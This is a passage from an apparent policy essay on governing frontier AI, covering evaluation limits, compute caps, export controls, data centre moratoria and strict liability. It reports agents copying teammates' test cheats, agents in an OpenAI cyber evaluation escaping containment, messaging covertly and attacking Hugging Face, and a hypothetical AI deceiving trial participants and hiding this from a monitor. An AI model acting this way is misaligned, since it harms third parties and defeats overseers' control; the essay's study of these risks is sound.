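The rise from 7% to 33% had little to do with being in a team. When Vaid gave lone agents the sentence about acceptance, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record and no such sentence. Seeing an accepted cheat had a much larger effect, and adding a line that said an audit had overturned the decision only reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70%, compared with 32% of agents whose first record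 had been empty). This effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw its six neighbours' code without labels. Each network had one planted cheater. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest. When planted honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share was 12% after the same three rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread must depend a good deal on the task.

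The results also differ by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a single planted fault, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the study doesn't measure how often such cheating starts in ordinary use.

An evaluator who tested GPT-5.6 Luna alone would have found a mostly honest model. But it takes little work to add a file showing that a teammate cheated and had the work accepted, and Vaid recommends that evaluations of frontier models let agents see the graded work of others. This risk is therefore partly a property of a single model, which testers can detect if they show the model such work. Detecting the risk is harder when the agents belong to different firms and no tester has access to them all.

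Liability for the company that runs the agents is probably the structural measure that fits best, because that company controls the shared record and decides when work counts as accepted. Vaid suggests that the company should accept code only after hidden tests, and should pass on honest agents' warnings before accepting it. A company that had to pay for the damage would have a reason to do both.

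### What people build around a model

A released model can improve through what Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call "non-model gains". These have three main sources: users spend more computing power while the model answers, build better software and tools around it, or combine it with restricted assets that its developer never had, such as classified data. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, which runs the kind of pre-release testing they criticise.

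Extra computing power narrows the lead of the best models. One technique let a small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several well-known benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Specialised data can improve performance as much as training with a thousand times more computation would. These gains are cheap compared with training a model, and anyone can copy a good method of linking a model to tools once it is published.

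Barnett and Thiergart explain why a test can show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In a cyber benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type. Researchers at Project Naptime then gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. The 5% correctly measured what the first team had got out of the model, but it was a lower bound on the model's ability, and testers have no principled way of knowing how far the true limit lies above such a figure. A model may also learn a missing step from material in its prompt. GPT-6 Astra, which scored zero on Irregular's hardest challenges and later broke into AISI's hardest network, fits this pattern.

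Barnett and Thiergart are less pessimistic about testing for misuse than about testing for harm by the model itself. But testers lose much of their advantage over attackers if someone steals the model or the developer publishes its weights, the numbers that make it up. Further training might force a model to reveal a skill it is hiding, but only if people can supply examples of that skill, which they can't do for attacks no human has thought of. Some testers set traps by giving a model a chance to do harm when it appears that no one is watching. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* explains that a trap can expose a badly behaved model but can't show that a model is well behaved, because the model may recognise the trap.

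Testers can partly address this problem. They can ask what an attacker with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than look for the model's absolute limit. They can also test it again after release when a new technique appears, and try to forecast how much extra computing power will add to its abilities. Goemans and colleagues are less hopeful about forecasting what outsiders will build around a model, or what a government could do with secret data.

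Structural measures also have trouble with these risks. A compute cap on training doesn't stop anyone from running an existing model for longer or giving it better tools. Cloud companies could watch for suspicious use, but that can conflict with privacy law and may not be commercially workable. If a firm's software makes a model much more capable, product liability can reach the firm, but only if someone can identify it.

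One objection is that the underlying model still limits what these additions can achieve. Google's Big Sleep, the first agent based on a language model to discover a zero-day, used a frontier model or something close to it. Goemans and colleagues reply that even if the additions don't improve the best performance, they let more people reach a dangerous level. A cap on training compute would remain mostly effective if the objection is right, but if the reply is right, legislators would have to lower the cap or also limit the computing power used to run models.

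### Harm before release

In July 2026, a test itself led to harm. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation in which a model has to attack software through a specified flaw, and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another, set up a shared message board, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

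METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the nonprofit Redwood Research helped write, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the same title.

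Many of the agents had impossible tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Most agents had already found the right answer by cheating. Their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had found it, so they looked for clues about the scorer and ways to fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

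The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents also broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

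OpenAI had received warnings. Agents had begun leaving each other messages during training in May, and one internal team noticed some of this later that month. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about an earlier ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents' activity crashed an internal service, OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own agents on July 20.

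OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot". The company blames the models' habits of cheating to score well, persisting with impossible tasks, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. It also blames itself for running internal tests without the protections it gives released products. In a later experiment, the product version's instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. It paused some training, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

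METR concluded that the group had achieved things a lone agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with a long time to work. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the rest. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined in, though they recognised that it was outside their assignment and unethical. A few others refused. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, and OpenAI and METR agreed on its questions. Those questions did not include how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the safeguards were adequate. METR also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

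A law requiring tests before release would not have covered the research model. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had already made this point, comparing AI developers to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must take strong security measures long before anyone deploys anything. Barnett and Thiergart had also warned that training a misaligned model or using it internally could itself lead to a loss of control.

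Better testing could still have helped. ExploitGym measured whether models could break into software, but the trouble came from what they would do to score well. OpenAI has since built an evaluation for that. Outsiders can test a company's defences as well as its models. The podcast host Robert Wiblin describes a METR exercise in which a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic, working out how a hostile version of its model Claude might launch a rogue copy of itself there. But testing a model with its safeguards off becomes more dangerous as models become more capable. Rules that apply from the start of training, such as requirements for isolation, monitoring and stopping a run after a serious alert, would reduce that danger whatever the test scores.

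### What liability and licensing miss

The Hugging Face attack suits liability best of these risks. It had an identifiable victim, a known culprit and a detailed record of what happened, although OpenAI supplied much of that record itself. Gradual disempowerment has none of these. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk with no single agent or defining event behind it, and concludes that much of the work of managing it would have to come later, for example by ensuring that people's basic needs are met. Bookkeepers who lose work to an AI system have usually suffered no legal wrong, even if there are millions of them, so they would have no one to sue.

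Licensing has a related weakness because an authority judges each applicant separately. Every developer might deserve its licence even as they continued to race one another, or as their customers rapidly replaced people. Goemans and colleagues add that licensing is difficult to apply to models whose weights anyone can download, may favour established companies, and can become a paperwork exercise. OpenAI would almost certainly have held a licence in July 2026, since it had a safety framework, a security team and monitoring tools. The licence would have helped only if its conditions had covered internal research and someone had enforced them after the alert in June.

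Compute caps, moratoria and taxes on AI revenue can address risks that liability and licensing miss, because they apply even when no one is at fault and no license applicant is unfit. They also depend more than the other measures on other countries adopting them. A country that adopts them alone may fall behind its rivals, which would put its government under the same competitive pressure that the measures were meant to relieve.

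## Limits on computing power

A compute cap limits the computing power used for frontier AI. Code and finished models can be copied for almost nothing, but a frontier training run takes thousands of specialised chips, which can't be copied like software. Nvidia designs most of these chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A government that can influence these three companies can influence how much computing power others get, but it would still have to keep the limit effective as the technology changes.

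### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate the size of a training run before it starts. For a language model, the usual formula is:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, several times the EU's threshold.

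An inspector can check that figure against the hardware. Nvidia's H100, the chip that most proposals use as a unit, peaks at about 10^15 operations per second and might average 40% of that in a large run. Ten thousand of them would take about 104 days to train the model above. If the developer reports a much smaller run but its chips were busy for all 104 days, it would need to explain the discrepancy.

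Counting rules can change an estimate of training compute more than tenfold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion per token. With nearly 15 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP counting only the parameters in use and 6 × 10^25 counting all of them. Only the first figure reflects the work the chips did, so a cap has to be written in terms of operations rather than model size.

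A limit on computing power must also specify which operations count toward a model's total. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposes a very broad definition in an appendix to his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He counts every operation that could have affected the model's output, including data preparation, fine-tuning and running the model. If another AI system wrote some of the training data, that system's computation counts too, and so on back until a human has significantly changed the material. This definition closes several loopholes in principle, but a developer that trains on text from the web would struggle to identify which AI systems wrote it.

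### Two caps, a thousandfold apart

Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the same essay, proposes capping the total computation behind any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and the speed of running a model at 10^20 FLOP per second. About 100,000 H100s at peak performance would reach the speed limit. Aguirre means the caps as a backstop against superintelligence. He concedes that a cap probably won't stop human-level systems capable of serious harm unless it is quite low, and he leaves those systems to strict liability and licensing.

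The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, wants a much lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains MIRI's draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead and which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. That is less than DeepSeek-R1's training took, but people could keep using existing models. The basic design dates back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" that no state could exceed and a lower "Danger Threshold" above which states would regulate.

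| | Aguirre | MIRI's draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting starts at | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second | 10^22 FLOP |
| Limit on training | 10^27 FLOP, including the running of the model | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model |
| Limit on running speed | 10^20 FLOP per second | None |
| Main check | Developers' reports, later backed by security features in the chips | Inspectors at monitored sites |
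| After a breach | Chips lose their licence to run; courts can order a halt | More monitoring, surrender of chips, sanctions, and force as a last resort |

For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, Aguirre's cap would allow about 11 trillion parameters and MIRI's about 11 billion. The 400-billion-parameter model from the example would need only a report under Aguirre's scheme, but its training compute would be 36 times MIRI's limit.

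Aguirre would have developers report to a national regulator, at first with well-documented quarterly estimates and eventually with cryptographic proof of the computation attached to every output. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a treaty with a more intrusive process, which relies partly on testing for runs below the cap. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP sends its code, data and estimated FLOP to a new international body. American and Chinese on-site inspectors must both approve the run. The body then monitors the run, may ask to see the model at checkpoints, and can pause training if it finds something alarming.

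States would also have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. A cluster that size would take about five years to reach the banned level, but only about 18 days to reach the level at which reporting starts. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies and police to find undeclared chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Either side could demand an inspection at short notice.

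A state accused of a breach would have five days to answer. The treaty's executive council, initially just the United States and China, could then impose extra monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could launch targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. The council would have to decide unanimously, so either country could presumably block a finding against itself. The other would then have to act alone or give the 12 months' notice needed to withdraw.

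### How much the chips could enforce

Aguirre's scheme depends on chips that enforce the rules themselves. A chip could confirm its location, block connections to chips outside an approved list, or stop after a set number of operations until the regulator renewed its licence. Phones already contain security hardware that works on similar principles, and Aguirre thinks the relevant AI chips have what they need for a first version.

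Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, assessed 20 such mechanisms and found that the ones most needed for a treaty are the least developed. Regulators could use some cruder methods today. Cloud companies already record which chips a customer uses and for how long, for billing. Software has identified AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy, but in tests where nobody was trying to disguise it. Electricity meters can show that a site is doing a lot of computing, but not whether it is training a model or simulating the climate. Governments have relied on figures reported by developers for their own compute thresholds, and Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States nor Britain had set up an independent technical means of checking them.

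Chips that count their own operations would be a large improvement, and engineers have proposed three ways to build them. The cheapest is to adapt the performance counters already on an H100. But Nvidia designed these for debugging, and users can access them through the chip's control software, so someone determined to cheat could probably bypass them. The second design puts thousands of tiny locks across the chip, and each part works only if its lock has a valid licence. Ten thousand locks would take up less than 1% of an H100, but each is physically exposed. The third design puts a single security processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor all traffic in and out of the chip. It is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the chip down.

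None of the designs had a working prototype in the research Ansari reviewed. Ansari relies on an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the new chips, and that it would take another four years for enough of them to be in use. Ansari suggests governments settle for chips that show evidence of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, because no chip will withstand everything a state can do to it. Even with that easier standard, a cap adopted now would have to rely on inspectors and paperwork for at least its first five and a half years. Chipmaking may also have spread to more countries by then, which would make it harder to put the counters in every chip.

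### How a fixed cap loses its force

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor of r each year, a fixed cap permits ten times the effective computation after log 10 / log r years, or about 2.1 years if r is 3. At that rate, after a little more than four years, a developer under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP could train a model that would have taken 10^26 FLOP when the cap began.

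In the best-known measurement, which covers language models up to 2023, the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, so the tenfold gain would take 2.2 years. The estimate has wide margins of error, and the rate may have changed since. Scher and colleagues worry that AI systems will speed up AI research. If the reduction reached tenfold a year, a cap would have to be lowered tenfold every year to keep limiting performance to the same level. But some efficiency gains may appear only in very large training runs, and a cap would stop developers from finding those.

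A comparison of two models suggests that a compute cap can fail to limit capability. GPT-4, released in 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, released less than two years later, is much better at mathematics and programming, though it was trained with less than half as much computation. A compute cap designed to block models stronger than GPT-4 would have allowed R1.

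The regulator could lower the cap every year. If training the same model took a third as much computation each year, Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to about 3.7 × 10^25 within three years, close to the computation used to train the 400-billion-parameter model above. Aguirre accepts that the cap may have to come down, and that computation might eventually become irrelevant as a measure. MIRI's treaty lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds in an emergency for up to 30 days before the council has to approve. The treaty also restricts research that would make training much more efficient, which is probably the weakest part of the plan. Capping computation is attractive because chips are scarce and countable, but ideas are neither, so the treaty has to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to enforce the research restrictions.

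A developer can also save computation by building on existing work. In distillation, a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and related kinds of reuse can cut training computation by a factor of up to about ten, as much as two years of improvements in algorithms would. Enlarging a trained model instead of starting again saves between 20% and 76%. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators add the saving back when checking whether a model exceeds a threshold. Aguirre's definition goes further and counts the older model's computation in full.

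Spending more computation when the model runs has a similar effect. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, using 100 to 1,000 times more than usual on each answer can usually replace about 99% of the training computation. For mathematics and programming, larger increases can reduce training computation by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. This would be too expensive for serving millions of customers, but a government or a criminal group with one valuable target might be willing to pay. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the EU's threshold and the revoked American one both ignore this computation. The tools for controlling it at run time are more mature than those for chips, and 15 of the 20 that Ansari examined build on technology already in commercial use. But none was adequate against a capable state running the model itself. Demand is also growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's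 *AI scaling* (November 2026), capacity for running AI agents is growing 4.6-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold for total computing capacity.

Over time, a fixed cap permits increasingly capable models but also constrains more developers. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will have passed two common thresholds by the end of 2028. They projected the total computation available for AI, assumed that developers would keep dividing it among large and small models as they did from 2017 to 2023, and counted the models above each threshold.

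| Training computation | Models in April 2025 | Forecast for the end of 2028 (90% interval) | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | about 30 | 103 to 306 | 165 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 45 to 148 | 81 |

A cap at 10^26 FLOP would have affected almost nobody in early 2025, but by the end of 2028 it would block about 80 models. Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far, and found that it would catch 14 to 16 models each year. Such a threshold may suit a testing requirement, but it would not work as a cap, because it would rise with the training runs it was meant to limit.

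### Export controls as a cap on some countries

The closest thing to a compute cap now in force is probably the American system of chip export controls, which restricts some countries but not American developers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, has limited sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. It loosened this policy in January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences for Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips with case-by-case review. But on May 31, BIS confirmed that the licence requirement also covers the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as the legal analysis *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

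Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other people's data centres. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. This is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, which score about 15,800 each. Data centres that already served such customers at that level have 90 days to get a licence.

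The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says that the rule exempts American companies that file monthly reports, as well as the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

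As a cap, this rule has some gaps. It limits how much computing power a company can rent at once but not the total, so a customer with 760 H100s could pass 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year without a licence. A company could also rent from several data centres, each below the threshold. The rule adds up the capacity of "linked" centres that share work as a single system, which should catch most attempts to spread one training run across them, but only if suppliers know about the links. BIS can also grant a licence to exceed the threshold.

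The controls are meant to keep a rival from catching up and do nothing to slow the companies at the frontier. Whether the controls reduce the risk of a catastrophe depends on how American developers use a longer lead, which could let them be more careful or just get further ahead. The controls also show that a government can set a limit in units of computing power and enforce it, at least roughly, without testing anybody's model.

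### Halts on data centre building

American states and towns have been restricting data centres. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill with a one-year halt on permits for large data centres (French, 2026, *New York lawmakers pass first-in-nation data center moratorium*). On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul imposed a halt by executive order. Data Center Watch (2026) describes it as the first statewide moratorium in *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*. It covers new projects that need more than 50 megawatts. It lasts up to a year while the state writes rules to protect the environment and the electricity grid (Associated Press, 2026, *New York won't build big data centers for a year*). By December, a bill with stricter rules was on its way to the governor (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*).

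Other states have moved more cautiously. By July, legislators in 14 states had introduced restrictions, and Maine's governor had vetoed a moratorium passed by the legislature. Local governments have done more. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. State legislators' attitudes have changed too. Bernard (2026), in *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, counted 473 data centre bills for the 2026 sessions, of which about 11% offered builders new or larger incentives, compared with about 32% of bills in previous years.

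Unlike a cap on training, a moratorium on building data centres doesn't restrict what anyone does with existing ones, and builders can go to another state. A site just under New York's limit could power about 35,000 H100s, enough to train a model with 10^26 FLOP in under three months, and more efficient chips will do more with the same electricity. If many states adopted moratoriums, they would slow the growth of computing power for all AI uses, including chatbots and hospital software.

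These halts spread while governments were busy setting up tests for AI models, so testing evidently did not crowd out this kind of structural measure. But people supported the halts because they objected to the effects on electricity, water and their surroundings, and safety campaigners probably could not turn those objections into support for a cap on training. Someone who objects to a data centre next door may not mind the same training run elsewhere.

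### Whether a crude limit is worth having

A cap applies before training and doesn't depend on anyone finding a danger, so it would cover a system that its developer never meant to release, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Hiding ten thousand chips and their electricity supply is also much harder than hiding a skill from testers, which a model may be able to do.

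The usual objection is that computation is a poor guide to danger. Governor Newsom made it when he vetoed California's SB 1047, which applied mainly to models above 10^26 FLOP. His message, which Pistillo and Villalobos quote, asked whether lawmakers should instead "evaluate the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". This is some of the clearest evidence that testing can get in the way of other measures, because here the promise of a more precise method served as an argument against a rule based on computation. (SB 1047 used a threshold, though, and would not have capped anything.)

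Aguirre calls computation a "very imperfect" proxy but defends capping it because people can measure and verify it. His argument is strongest if the aim is to prevent a leap far beyond existing systems, since the cap then only has to be right to within a factor of ten or so. It is much weaker if the concern is a model of moderate size with one dangerous skill.

How much a cap restricts harmless uses depends almost entirely on where it is set. Hardly anyone would have noticed a cap of 10^27 FLOP in 2025, but a cap of 10^24 would prevent companies from training replacements for models that people already use every day. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this. They also list lost benefits from AI, losses for industry and financial markets, the end of the American lead, leaks of secrets through inspections and some risk of authoritarian abuse, but they consider all of this better than a race to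 superintelligence. Their proposed treaty would also allow exceptions, for example for medical systems. Somebody would have to decide which systems qualify, which would make the cap partly a licensing scheme.

Limits on computing power also need other countries to join. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that under a pact between the two countries, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Aguirre is more optimistic about enforcement, because once the law sets a limit, checking it would mostly involve a handful of large companies. This answers the worry about mass surveillance well but the worry about rivals only partly, since it works only while those companies make nearly all the chips, and a country under export controls has a strong incentive to make its own.

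MIRI's researchers admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, but say this is often true of a policy until a crisis changes it. They suggest that the United States and China begin with small steps, such as tracking their own chips and telling each other about large training runs. Those steps would be useful even if no cap followed, but they would take years to set up, and every improvement in algorithms during that time would make the eventual cap harder to get right. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result to a third each year, then after a wait of five and a half to eight years for chips that count their own operations, a given amount of computation could do what takes 400 to 6,500 times as much today.

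## Strict liability in place of required testing

Under strict liability, a court makes the developer pay after its system has done harm, and the developer decides beforehand which precautions are worth their cost. If it expects to pay the full cost of any harm, nobody has to order it to run tests, because testing saves it money. Liability also doesn't require a legislature to choose a number in advance, as a cap on computing power does, when the right number keeps changing.

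### One accident under three rules

Tort law lets people sue whoever harmed them, even without a contract between them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical accident that seems less far-fetched now than it did then. Researchers at an AI company ask a powerful new model to write a computer worm, to see whether it can. The worm escapes through a weakness in the company's containment, spreads to millions of machines and causes great damage.

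Negligence is the default rule, so a victim has to prove that the company's carelessness caused the damage. The court would look at what other developers do, whether the company broke any safety law, and what experts think. If the containment was as good as other developers' and nobody knew of the weakness, the company might well win, and the owners of the machines would bear the loss.

Under strict liability, the victims would win by proving that the worm came from this company and damaged their machines, however good the containment was.

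American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Judges consider how large the risk is, how much of it remains when people are careful, and how common and valuable the activity is. Having a model write worms might well qualify, since few companies do it and the damage could be enormous. But judges rarely add activities to this category, and they have usually refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. If the company had released the model and a customer had made the worm, the victims would probably have had to prove negligence.

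Strict liability and negligence may differ less than they appear to. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University and the best-known advocate of strict liability for AI, argues that negligence law fails when a model does something nobody could have predicted or prevented, because the company took every precaution it should have. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replies that running or releasing such a model can itself be careless. He cites a British judge's remark in a 1951 case about a cricket ground that if people can't play there without substantial risk, cricket "should not be played there at all". He also found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was unforeseeable.

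### The argument for putting liability first

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, starts from the economics of pollution. A developer keeps the profit from a risky system, while strangers bear most of the risk. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he imagines a system with a 50% chance of earning $100 billion and a one in a million chance of destroying the world. At $10 million a life, roughly the value American regulators use, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion, so the expected loss is $80 billion. That exceeds the expected gain of $50 billion, but the bet is still very attractive to the company because it can lose no more than it owns.

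Making a company pay for harm would change which tests it finds worth running. Suppose a test costs $5 million and has a one in ten chance of finding a flaw that is cheap to fix and would otherwise do $100 million of harm. The test prevents $10 million of harm on average, so a developer that expects to pay for the harm will run it. If the chance were one in fifty, the test would prevent only $2 million of harm, and the developer would rightly skip it. To require the right tests, a regulator would need these figures for each one. Weil doubts that Congress or an agency could get them, since even the leading companies don't know how to make very capable systems safe.

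He prefers strict liability to negligence for the same reason. A developer can usually avoid a finding of negligence by following established practice, so it gains little from inventing a better test. Under strict liability, it gains from anything that prevents harm, including waiting six months for better tools.

Weil used to advocate a carbon tax, but he thinks a tax on AI would work badly. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, while two AI models of the same size can carry very different risks, which is also a problem for compute caps. Climate damage is also nearly impossible to trace to one emitter, but harm from AI will often be traceable to a particular system.

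### Paying for a catastrophe that did not happen

Compensation can't deter a developer from risking a catastrophe so large that it would bankrupt the company or leave no working courts. Weil would therefore add punitive damages to compensation in smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

In his example, an AI system is running a clinical trial of a risky drug and can't recruit enough people honestly. It deceives and coerces them into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers and from a weaker, more trusted AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, each of whom suffers $100,000 of harm:

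compensation = 100 × $100,000 = $10 million

The jury also finds that deploying this system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, with average harm of $1 trillion:

punitive damages = 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion, or $20 million for each participant

A $2 billion award matches the risk only if such a lawsuit was certain to follow. If one deployment in ten led to a case like this, a developer would expect to pay $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the award would have to be $20 billion. Weil seems to intend such a correction, because in the interview he talks about spreading the unrealised risk over the cases that do reach court. He would also award more where precautions against the small accident would have made the large one less likely too, since developers might otherwise learn only to suppress small accidents.

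Two rules in American law are obstacles to such awards. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which a victim of an AI accident could seldom prove. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. Legislatures can't repeal the second rule, a constitutional limit on the ratio of punitive damages to compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that the Constitution would allow few awards much above nine times the compensation, and Weil's is 200 times. His method produces high ratios whenever a small accident points to a large risk.

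Jurors would have to come up with the 0.2% themselves after hearing rival experts. Weil admits that this is difficult but points out that a regulator has to make a similar guess earlier, before anyone knows how the system failed. He thinks rough figures would do as long as they aren't biased in one direction. The economist Robin Hanson had earlier proposed limiting jurors' discretion with a fixed formula, based on a checklist of ways AI could kill everyone. Weil finds the formula arbitrary and thinks jurors would keep much of their discretion, since many items on the list can't be answered yes or no. He is probably right, but his own method is very sensitive to the jury's guess. If the jury chose 0.02%, the award would fall to $200 million, and experts on AI risk often disagree by more than a factor of ten.

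### The duty to insure

A developer that doesn't believe its model is dangerous won't expect to pay damages, so Weil would require liability insurance, with more cover for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could get neither an affordable policy nor enough capital from investors to do without one couldn't deploy the model. Insurers lose money when they underestimate a risk, so they are likely to be more cautious than an enthusiastic founder. Weil suggests combining this with licensing. A regulator would estimate the worst harm a model could do and set the required cover, instead of simply granting or refusing a licence. The insurer would then set the price, probably after seeing test results.

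Weil believes that insurance policies now cover at most about $10 billion, roughly the value regulators place on a thousand lives. His original paper assumed that harm of up to $1 trillion was insurable. He would now start with a low limit and count any possible harm above it towards punitive damages. He would raise the limit if a developer showed that it could buy $100 billion of cover.

In principle, punitive damages address harms too large to insure, but only if somebody has to plan for them. California and New York, among other states, generally don't let companies insure against punitive damages. Unless legislators changed that, a cautious insurer would price only the risk of ordinary accidents, while a developer that doubted the danger would still judge the risk of a catastrophe.

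### Shavell's four conditions

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell argued that whether liability works better than regulation depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. He concluded that many dangerous activities call for both.

Frontier developers know far more about their models than any regulator, which favours liability, but they can also choose not to investigate the dangers. Ramakrishnan argues that a company that does investigate creates evidence for future plaintiffs, both that its model can cause the harm and that it knew. The $5 million test could therefore end up costing the company more than $5 million. Strict liability helps a little, since plaintiffs no longer need to prove carelessness, but it makes proof of causation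 more damaging. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights or keep the model on its own servers. Publishing is riskier, but it leaves no logs to show that this model helped in an attack. Strict liability also removes a reason not to publish, which is that a jury in a negligence case might hold the riskier choice against the developer.

This is a serious problem for the idea that liability can replace required testing, because society relies on developers to discover the risks. Weil's punitive damages would depend on how large the risk was rather than on what the company knew, which removes one reason for the company to stay ignorant. But the company's own test results would often be the best evidence of the risk's size.

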